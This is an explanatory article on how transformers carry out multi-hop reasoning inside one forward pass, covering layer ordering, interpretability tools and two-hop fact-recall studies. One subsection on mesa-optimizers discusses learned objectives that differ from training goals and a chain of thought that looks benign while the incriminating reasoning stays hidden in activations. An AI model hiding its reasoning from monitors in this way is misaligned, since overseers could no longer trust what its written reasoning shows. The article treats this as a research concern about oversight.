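# Multi-step reasoning and look-ahead inside a transformer's forward pass

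## How layers order the steps of a computation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one run from input to output, through every layer once. Some questions take several steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If a model answers such a question with its first word, it either carried out the steps inside the forward pass, which is called latent reasoning, or got the answer another way, such as by having memorized it. In chain of thought, the model instead writes out intermediate reasoning, which becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterwards.

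Researchers have looked for latent steps in language models, in small networks that find paths through graphs, and in a chess network. Their results all depend on the fact that layers run in a fixed order.

### What a layer does

At each token's position, the model keeps a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result to it, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

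A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head, working at a given position, assigns weights to that position and the ones before it and copies in a weighted mix of what their streams hold. The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix. Much of the retrieval of facts seems to happen in the MLPs. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as two additions:

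h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ stands for the residual stream at all positions after layer ℓ, and h₀ for the input tokens turned into vectors.

### The ordering rule

The rule follows from what stands inside the brackets. The input to layer ℓ is hₗ₋₁, which is the sum of h₀ and everything that layers 1 to ℓ−1 have added. Nothing from a higher layer is in it. So only later layers can use a result that layer ℓ computes, whether at the same position or at another one. (There is a small refinement: the MLP comes after attention, so the MLP in layer ℓ can use what attention in layer ℓ has just fetched. Two MLP lookups in a row still need two layers.)

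A later position can't get around this, even though the model has already finished computing the earlier positions. Layer 3 at the tenth token reads the output of layer 2 at tokens one to ten. It can't use a result from layer 5 at the fourth token, even if the model computed that result several seconds earlier. Later layers can pass information to earlier ones only through a written token, which enters the model again at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also observes that chain of thought is the only path from later layers to earlier ones in a transformer.

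The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, so no head can use another's output from that layer. The same is true of the neurons in its MLP. Widening a layer therefore lets it do more at once, but a longer chain of dependent steps requires more layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with one round of attention and one MLP, so a forward pass has at most 192 sequential stages, however many neurons each stage has.

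Elhage and colleagues found a very small example of serial computation in models with attention but no MLPs. If a text mentions "Mira Solberg" and later repeats "Mira", a pair of heads can predict "Solberg". A head in the first layer records, at every position, the token that came just before. A head in the second layer then attends to the position where the recorded token is "Mira" and copies the token at that position. These second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, appeared only in models with at least two attention layers, because they need the information recorded by the first layer.

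The same constraint applies to recalling facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Suppose a model with 12 layers receives this prompt. The question has two hops, or fact lookups. The first goes from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the bridge entity, who isn't mentioned in the prompt. The second goes from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

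Suppose the MLP in layer 5 completes the first lookup by adding a vector for John Lennon to the residual stream at the position of "Imagine", and the weights of layer 8 store the fact about Lennon's spouse. Attention in layer 6 or 7 can then copy the Lennon vector to the last position, the MLP in layer 8 can use it to look up Yoko Ono, and layers 9 to 12 can carry the result to the output.

If the second fact is stored in layer 3 instead, the model still completes "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly, because the name is in the input. It fails on the two-hop question, because layer 5 adds the Lennon vector to the residual stream after layer 3 has already run, and no later layer stores the second fact. If the model first writes "John Lennon", the name becomes part of the input, and layer 3 can retrieve the fact.

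Balesni and colleagues estimate that two facts would be in the right order by chance about half the time if facts were spread evenly across the layers. They treat this as a lower bound, since a model may store a fact more than once. In the 12-layer model, if each fact is stored in one layer picked at random, the second fact is in a later layer than the first in 66 of 144 cases, or 46%. One extra copy of the second fact, also in a random layer, raises this to 62%.

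In real models, unlike in the toy example, a fact tends to be spread over the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers, and even one hop can take several stages. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues, describes a study that split a single-hop question into four stages at different depths. A model can therefore fit considerably fewer hops than it has layers. The survey also covers theoretical results on how depth limits serial computation.

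### Reading activations and changing them

A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. "Yoko Ono" could come from a direct association between her name and "Imagine", and Pan and colleagues report that such shortcuts are common. To check whether the model took both steps, researchers study its activations, the numbers that the network computes on a particular input. Some methods only read the activations, while others change them and measure the effect on the output. The choice of method greatly affects how strong the evidence is.

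The logit lens is the simplest tool for reading a model's intermediate layers. At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same step to the stream at an intermediate layer, which amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. If "Lennon" ranks near the top at layer 5, that suggests the first hop has happened by then.

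If the logit lens decodes nothing sensible from a layer, though, one can conclude very little, because the output step fits the last layer and earlier layers may represent the same thing in a different form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for the language models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer that brings the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. This gives much better predictions, but it trains the lens to find the final answer, so a bridge entity that never reaches the output has no obvious reason to show up in it.

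Researchers can use a probe to test for any information they have labels for. For example, they can record layer-5 activations on thousands of questions about songs and train a small classifier to predict the performer from those activations. If the classifier does well on new songs, the information is present at layer 5 in a form the classifier can extract. A powerful classifier may compute part of the answer itself, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

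A probe can decode information from a model's activations that the model does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments that removed a property, such as part of speech, from a model's representations after a probe had found it there. High probe accuracy did not guarantee a large drop in the model's own performance. A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet changing those activations no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, changing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

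The order in which results become decodable also doesn't reliably match the order in which the model computes them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that on multi-hop questions, the final answer often becomes decodable at the last token as early as the bridge entities do at the subject token, or earlier. This should never happen on a simple reading of the 12-layer example. The model may have taken a shortcut, or the bridge entity may have been present earlier in a form the method missed. Which of these happened can't be determined from decoding alone.

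Activation patching gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it replaces an activation with one from another run and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The user runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second, replacing the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

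For the two-hop question, the second prompt could name the song "Halo", which Beyoncé performs, so that the answer is Jay-Z. Suppose that patching in the activation at the title's position after layer 5 changes the model's output from "Yoko Ono" to "Jay-Z". That activation might encode the bridge entity (Beyoncé), the title itself, or the finished answer. A better control takes the activation from "The birthplace of the performer of Halo is". If the patched model still outputs "Jay-Z", the activation can't merely have contained the answer to its own prompt, which asks for a birthplace.

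The direction of the swap also matters, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains. Putting an activation from a normal run into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the normal one is necessary. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks the result. If A and B are backups for each other, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one does no visible harm.

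Patching a component can restore the answer even when earlier layers computed the step. A component in layer 8 of the normal run, for example, has already received the normal results of layers 1 to 7. Any patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, sometimes by replacing it with its average. A drop in performance shows only that performance depended on something the component provided, which may have been as general as the information that the text is in English. A small drop doesn't show that the component did nothing, because other components may compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda point to attention heads that take over when others fail, and cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

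All of these tools are used to analyze some unit of the network, and single neurons are often a poor choice because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, since it means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model meant to disentangle these features. It is trained to represent one layer's activations with a few active features from a large dictionary, and to reconstruct the original activations from those features as closely as possible. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as John Lennon.

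That gives a readable list of what may be present at a layer, with no labels needed in advance. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, and an active feature, like anything else a probe can find, may have no effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features by how much a probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number that ranked high only on the first. So showing that a model computed a bridge entity and then used it requires intervening on its activations as well as reading them.

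### Look-ahead, search and mesa-optimizers

The same caution applies to claims that a network plans. "Planning" can mean three different things, which a maze-solving network can illustrate.

Look-ahead means using representations of future moves or states to choose the present output. The maze network has look-ahead if it represents the square it will reach in three steps and this representation influences its first step, even if it considers only one route. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, whose internal state encodes the sequence of box moves that solves the puzzle. This encoding is evidence of look-ahead, but by itself it does not show whether the agent considered another sequence.

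Search also requires generating several alternatives, comparing them and choosing among them. To search, the maze network would have to represent at least two routes and choose its next step by comparing them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly separates a plan's horizon from awareness of its branches. A network could represent moves far ahead along one route without ever evaluating a second.

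A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process towards its own objective, called the mesa-objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. It defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The training process is also an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for good weights.

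Nobody writes the mesa-objective down, so it can differ from what the training rewarded. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned the objective of reaching doors or that of reaching red things, and it would behave the same in training either way. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in effectively but doesn't search for ways to do so. A harmless network that scores four routes by length and takes the shortest would arguably count as one, so the label alone doesn't measure danger.

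The location of the serial steps matters to people who worry about this sort of hidden optimization. They can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is an optimizer, so they have to find the algorithm inside it. A network can score several options in parallel in one layer, but it has to generate them before it scores them and score them before it chooses. Within one forward pass these stages need successive layers, so the model's depth limits how much search can fit. A longer search has to pass through written text, which people can read, although *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that the text may look benign while the incriminating part stays in the activations. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions because, if models struggled to combine even two facts without writing out the steps, they would probably also have to write out the far longer reasoning behind a serious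 harm. If a search does fit inside the forward pass, its parts will lie in different layers, and single features may also be spread over neurons in several layers (cross-layer superposition). Someone who examines one layer at a time might then find every part without recognizing the search.

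## Two-hop factual questions and where each lookup happens

A two-hop question is about the simplest problem that requires latent reasoning, and it is convenient to study because researchers know beforehand which intermediate result to look for. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave 45,595 prompts like this one to Meta's LLaMA 2 language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They built the prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered 52 kinds of question, such as "mother of a song's singer".

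Yang and colleagues tested each hop separately instead of measuring how often the models were right. A model may reach an answer by several routes at once, and the researchers wanted to detect the two-step route even when another route determined the output.

### Scoring the two hops

For the first hop they defined an internal entity recall score. It is the logit lens applied at one position, the last token of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'":

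EntRecₗ = log softmax(LayerNorm(xₗ) · W)[first token of the bridge entity's name]

Here xₗ is the residual stream at that position after layer ℓ, W is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step before unembedding. The softmax turns scores into probabilities, so the recall score is the logarithm of the probability that the lens assigns to the start of "Stevie Wonder".

Some names get a high probability in almost any context, so a single score means little. Yang and colleagues instead compared pairs of prompts. They swapped either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") and counted how often the original prompt gave Stevie Wonder the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With the song swapped, the rate peaked at 71% in the 7B model, 72% in the 13B model and 78% in the 70B model. With the relation swapped,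 the peaks were 63%, 64% and 76%. Yang and colleagues call this substantial evidence for the first hop, and the evidence is stronger in larger models.

The 71% is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from layer 31, the last layer of the 7B model (counting from zero). At that layer, the lens shows the model's prediction for the next word, and a singer's name could plausibly follow "the singer of 'Superstition'". Information that first appears in the last layer at that position also cannot reach the end of the prompt.

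The second hop needs a different measure. If the model uses the bridge entity, then recalling Stevie Wonder more strongly should make its answer to the two-hop prompt more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The consistency score measures how alike the two answers are:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's next-token probabilities after the one-hop and two-hop prompts. H is the cross-entropy, H(Q, P) = −Σ Pᵢ log Qᵢ, which is small when Q gives high probability to the tokens that are likely under P. Suppose the one-hop prompt gives "Lula" 60%, and treat all other tokens as a single token with the remaining 40%. If the two-hop prompt gives "Lula" 10%, the score is −1.15. If it gives it 50%, the score rises to −0.70. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so a model that names the same wrong mother both times is still consistent.

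Yang and colleagues then intervened. They nudged the residual stream at the end of the description in the direction that raises the recall score fastest,

x̂ₗ = xₗ + α ∇EntRec(xₗ),

and checked whether consistency begins to rise as α increases from zero. It did so in at most 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model. A network with random weights gives 50%. The evidence for the second hop is thus moderate, and making the model ten times larger didn't strengthen it.

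This test measures only the direction of the change, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. The 7B model's peak is also in layer 30, which leaves only one layer to use the nudge. That is little computation for looking up a fact, and some of the rises may have a simpler cause.

Both tests succeeded on the same prompt in at most 46% of cases in the 7B model, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the rate varied greatly by kind of question. For prompts such as "The national anthem of the country led by president Lazarus Chakwera is named", both tests succeeded in 68%, 82% and 66% of cases in the three models. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 kinds (23%) passed a threshold of 64%, which Yang and colleagues chose because it is 80% of 80%. In their abstract, they describe the pathway as used in more than 80% of such prompts, which is more than that threshold supports. However, they followed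 only one possible route, through one layer at a time, and they think the true rate of two-step reasoning may be higher.

### From the description to the last token

These scores show little about the order of events. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied that order in six models, four from the LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 families and two from the Pythia family. From 82,020 questions they drew two sets for each model. In the first, the model answered the two-hop question correctly and could also name the bridge entity when asked directly. In the second, it answered each hop correctly on its own but failed on the combination, so a missing fact can't explain the failure.

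To read the activations, they used Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to decode them. For the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the method records the activation at the song title after some layer. It then runs the model on an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Leonardo DiCaprio is an American actor") and ends in a placeholder, "x". The recorded activation replaces the one at "x", and the model continues the text. If the continuation describes John Lennon, the activation presumably encoded him. This works in early layers where the logit lens reveals nothing.

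The results suggest three stages.

The model resolves the first hop in the early layers, at the last token of the title, where the description of the bridge entity also ends. Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity there in 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model.

Attention then carries information from the title to the last token of the prompt, mostly in the middle layers. To test this, Biran and colleagues blocked attention between those two positions, seven layers at a time. If the model no longer gave the right answer, the blocked layers had been carrying information necessary for that answer. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token, using Patchscopes and decoding what each layer added to the residual stream. At least one of the three tests detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of the cases the model answered correctly.

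The second hop takes place at the last token. The target, Yoko Ono, becomes decodable there in the middle to upper layers. Later layers then make her name the top prediction, more often through their MLPs than through their attention.

The table gives the share of cases in which decoding worked and, in brackets, the average layer at which it first did.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity at the title, correct cases | Bridge entity at the title, failures | Answer at the last token, correct cases | Answer at the last token, failures |
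|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 73% (16.2) | 47% (17.5) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 71% (16.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 74% (13.5) | 40% (17.2) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 86% (30.7) | 50% (35.9) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 80% (14.1) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 77% (13.5) | 52% (17.2) |

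In every model the bridge entity appears before the answer, as the ordering rule requires if the model uses the bridge entity to find the answer. The bridge entity is nearly as easy to decode when the model fails as when it succeeds, so the first hop usually isn't what fails. Biran and colleagues could decode the answer at the last token much more often when the model was correct (71% to 86% of cases) than when it failed (33% to 65%).

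Even the lower figures are surprisingly high. In a third to two thirds of the failures, the right answer was apparently present at the last token, but the model wrote something else. Either the second lookup did happen and a competing answer overrode its result, or the decoding produced an answer that the activation didn't encode. The decoding could do this because Patchscopes lets the model go on computing after the swap. Given an activation that encodes only the song, the model could write that "Imagine" is a song by John Lennon, retrieving his name during the decoding run.

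In three of the six models (LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models), the bridge entity (Lennon, for example) became decodable at the last token later, on average, than the answer (Ono). Under the three-stage account, the bridge entity should appear first, because the last token receives it and then looks up the answer. The averages cover different sets of questions, so this doesn't refute the account. The last token may often receive something less than a full representation of the bridge entity.

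### Feeding a late activation into earlier layers

Biran and colleagues suspected that many failures occur because the first hop finishes too late for the second, as in the 12-layer model of the previous section.

The timing in the table only weakly supports this. In failures, the bridge entity first appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two. So Biran and colleagues tried an intervention they call back-patching. They ran a prompt, recorded the activation at one position after some layer, then reran the prompt with that activation inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The forward pass then continued as usual.

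The 12-layer model finds Lennon in layer 5 but stores the fact about his spouse in layer 3. One would record the residual stream at the title after layer 5, then run the model again and replace the stream at the title after layer 1 with the recorded one. Attention in layer 2 can then copy the Lennon vector to the last position, where the MLP in layer 3 can look up Yoko Ono.

Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on whether Biran and colleagues applied it at the title or at the last token. The activation comes from the same prompt, so back-patching gave the model no new information. It only let other layers work on what the model had already computed, including early layers that store facts the model uses for the first hop. A second pass through those layers often produces the right answer, which is good evidence that the model had the necessary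 facts and failed because of where in the network they were stored.

The success of back-patching is weaker evidence that the first hop in particular happened too late. Back-patching also gives the model extra layers of processing, which could help if the first hop finished in time but the second needed more layers. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching worked better at the last token than at the title, which Biran and colleagues take as a hint that the later stages fail more often.

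Some of the repairs may also be luck. A failure counted as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs at each position. Back-patching isn't a practical way to improve a model, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

### Answers that skip the bridge entity

All of this matters less if the models took shortcuts. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born (1984, the United States). A model could answer correctly without working out the year, because its training text often mentions Johansson and the United States together, or because the United States is a good guess for any question that asks for a country.

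Biran and colleagues had tried to screen out such cases. They dropped a question if the model also gave the right answer to a trimmed version, "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". In November 2024, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, the same five researchers who had devised the recall score, argued that this wasn't enough. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, they write that the filter overlooks direct associations between the head entity (here the song) and the answer. That seems a little harsh, since the second trimmed prompt is meant to catch those associations. But it only catches those that still produce the right answer despite the odd wording, and it can't reveal whether the model saw the song and answer together in training.

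To build their own test, SOCRATES, they chose pairs of well-known facts that people rarely mention together. They removed every question whose head entity and answer appear together, under any of their names, in any of about 4.8 billion documents. The documents come from six public collections, used as a substitute for training data because most developers don't publish theirs. They also removed questions where the bridge entity can be guessed from the head entity's name, as the United States can from "University of Washington". This left 7,232 questions.

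For each model, they also excluded questions it could answer with the head entity deleted, and outputs in which it wrote the bridge entity before the answer. Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions the model answers correctly, among the remaining questions for which it gets both single hops right. The two best of the 41 models they tested scored as follows.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
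|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The other 91 questions go through a city or a university, too few to support firm figures.

The overall score of about 8% almost entirely reflects the mix of questions in the test. Filtering removed most of the country questions and left the year questions, which make up 96% of the test. Yang and colleagues point out that a test made mostly of country questions would have made the same models look far more capable. The useful result is that, even with the usual shortcuts blocked, models from 2024 could usually combine two facts linked by a country but almost never two facts linked by a year.

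The country result comes from at most 166 questions, so it is somewhat suspect. Yang and colleagues checked it by also removing every question whose head entity and answer appear together in a Google search. For the five models with enough questions left, the score fell by only 3% of its value on average.

They can only speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often, which would give a model more practice at chaining them. When they ran Patchscopes on a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they could decode the bridge entity more often for country questions than for year questions. So at least part of the trouble with years seems to come from the first hop, where the model often doesn't form a clear representation of "1984" at the end of "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", even if it can output the year when asked.

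Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty. GPT-4o scored 92.8% with chain of thought and 7.6% without it. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step, but only internally, didn't help, and it scored 6.1%.

To see how much shortcuts matter, Yang and colleagues built a second test with nearly the same mix of questions but without the safeguards. Models scored about three times as high on it. Studies that don't control for shortcuts can therefore greatly overstate how often models reason in two steps, and this concern applies to the questions in the earlier work on LLaMA and Pythia.

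A possible shortcut from song to answer weakens some of the evidence on location more than the rest. It can't easily explain why strengthening the representation of Stevie Wonder changes what the model predicts about his mother. But blocking attention from the title to the last token would break both a shortcut and two-step reasoning, because both start from the title.

The cleanest single piece of evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a much weaker open model whose developers published its training data in order, along with 557 snapshots taken during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore check that a question's head entity and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. The model learned both single facts for 110 such questions. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it began to do so only after learning both facts. The numbers are small, but training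 sequences that contain both the head entity and the answer can't explain these results.

### What later studies changed

These figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of current frontier models. The findings about order and timing depend less directly on how good a model is, and later work has tested them further.

In two-hop questions, the lookups do happen in order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on facts about invented entities, which rules out shortcuts from ordinary text. By layer 5, the logit lens showed the bridge entity at the first relation's token, and after that layer the answer began to rise at the second relation's token. When they replaced the bridge entity's activation with one for the same entity from a different fact, the model usually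 still found the right answer late in training, so its upper layers were using the bridge entity rather than some trace of the original question.

Biran and colleagues expected longer chains to work similarly to two-hop ones, but *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that the early appearance of the final answer, described in the previous section, doesn't occur with two hops and becomes more common as hops are added. On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity is first decodable at the subject around layer 5 and the answer at the last token around layer 10, which is the expected order. With four hops, the final answer is first decodable around layer 4, before even the first bridge entity. In GPT-J, an older model, the first bridge entity still comes well before the final answer on average.

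The paper proposes a looser mechanism to explain this. Early MLP layers recall many loosely associated facts at once, at several positions, and later attention layers select the ones relevant to the answer. On this view, an orderly chain of lookups is only the most likely path, and the model can also strongly favor an answer based on the wording near the end of the question. Interventions partly supported this. In GPT-J, corrupting early-layer activations at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting those at the subject, but in Llama 3 8B it did much less. The study relied on Patchscopes, and because it didn't filter out questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text, some of its results may reflect the shortcuts that SOCRATES was designed to exclude.

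A second challenge is that models may not use later layers more for questions with more hops, as they should if each hop needs further layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) computed the average depth of the layers that mattered most for an answer, and found no increase with the number of hops in Llama or Qwen 3 models. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) observes that this average covered all the tokens of the generated answers, which could obscure an effect on the decisive token. It used short stories about family relations with single-token answers, and its results partly differ from the earlier ones. The stories state every fact, however, so the model has to combine facts but not recall them, and the question remains open for factual recall.

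*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives more direct support for the claim that the bridge entity can arrive too late. Shi took two-hop questions and inserted the model's own representation of the correct bridge entity at the end of its description, one layer at a time. This is a sharper test than back-patching because the experimenter knows what the inserted activation represents and varies only the layer where it arrives. Inserting it in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, while inserting it in late layers failed. The successful insertions achieved 60% to 90% of the best result one can hope for, since naming the entity outright in the question gave only 22% to 34%.

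Lateness may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained their small model on all the single facts but only some of the two-hop combinations. It learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had served as a second hop in training, and stayed near chance if it hadn't. They trace this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model answers a one-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only translate it into an output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up a fact from an internal representation of an entity. Training them on the missing facts in that internal form greatly improved the results. So did making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, which lets the model use the same lookup process twice.

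Large models may also fail because their high layers promote the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighs the right answer. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yu and others in which this often caused errors. This mechanism would fit the failures in which Biran and colleagues could decode the right answer but the model wrote a different one. Yu's team added a form of attention that lets lower layers use what higher layers have computed at other positions, which an ordinary transformer can't do. With this change, two-hop accuracy rose substantially. Models do even worse when they have learned one of the two facts only through fine-tuning.

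## Separately learned facts that models fail to combine

A model that learns two facts from separate documents during fine-tuning may fail to combine them at all. Balesni and colleagues showed this with invented facts, which rule out memorized answers and the other shortcuts described in the previous section.

### Two invented facts

The experiment used 693 made-up groups of three names. In one group, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The training data stated the two facts in every group separately. For 450 groups, it also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", once with the steps written out and once with only the answer. These examples were meant to teach the models to combine facts. With 30 paraphrases of each item, there were 68,580 training examples. The test consisted of two-hop questions about the other 243 groups.

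Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models learned the individual facts and did well on questions that required combining them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was at chance.

Accuracy can miss partial success, such as a model giving the right city slightly more probability than the others. So for Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which falls as the right answer gets more probability. Throughout training, the loss was about the same for the right answers as for answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the models weren't giving the right city extra probability.

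### Forcing the facts into the right order

This already counts against the idea that two-hop questions fail only because the facts are in the wrong order. If that were the only obstacle, accuracy should be around 50%, because about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance.

Balesni and colleagues then tested the idea directly on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They first trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first-hop facts (who is married to whom), then only layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts (who was born where), and finally all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran the three stages twice so that the model would forget less of what it had learned earlier.

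Accuracy on new two-hop questions didn't recover, and the loss fell only slightly and stayed close to chance. The test was imperfect because training in stages made the model worse at single facts and at written-out reasoning, and the last stage could have changed where some facts were stored. But the model still knew many of the facts and should have answered some of the questions if order were the only problem, so the right order is necessary but not enough.

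In a second intervention, Balesni and colleagues targeted the first hop by penalizing the model during training unless its activation after layer 10, at the end of "Russ's spouse", encoded Hay. The model learned to encode the bridge entity for the groups whose two-hop questions were in the training data, but not for the others. So the experiment couldn't show whether a successful first hop would have been enough for the model to answer the other groups' two-hop questions. The penalty also didn't reward the model for using the bridge entity afterwards.

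Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two representations of the bridge entity. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes "Hay" a likely output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to the vector produced by reading "Hay". Training doesn't force these two vectors to be alike. In the layer test, layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace from prompts that contained the name. On the two-hop question, they instead receive the lower layers' output at "Russ's spouse", which may not trigger the lookup even though the fact is stored in the right layers.

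### When one fact is natural

Models did better when only the first fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets that linked fictional people to real things, for example "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone and then asked about the real things, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. (Martin Odersky created Scala.)

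The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out any steps, well above chance. No training text could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so the result is strong evidence that a large language model can combine two facts in a single forward pass. But the model often failed to do so, since it would have scored about 65% if it had combined every pair of facts it knew.

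Models also did better than chance at combining two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of reasoning, because Russ and Showing then occur together and the model can learn a direct link between them. Putting both facts in the prompt, among ten unrelated groups, also helped. The model then doesn't have to recall the facts, since attention can find them in the text.

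Models can fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a birth year that takes two steps to find. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

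Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one natural fact makes such a difference. Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest an answer.

### A circuit that forms after long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an 8-layer transformer on a made-up world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts, plus many two-hop facts built from 95% of them. The other 5%, the reserved facts, appeared in training only on their own. A two-hop prompt consisted of three symbols, for an entity, a first relation and a second relation.

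After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training data but could answer at most 9% of new two-hop questions. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and by then it could answer nearly all of them, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. But accuracy on questions built from the reserved facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

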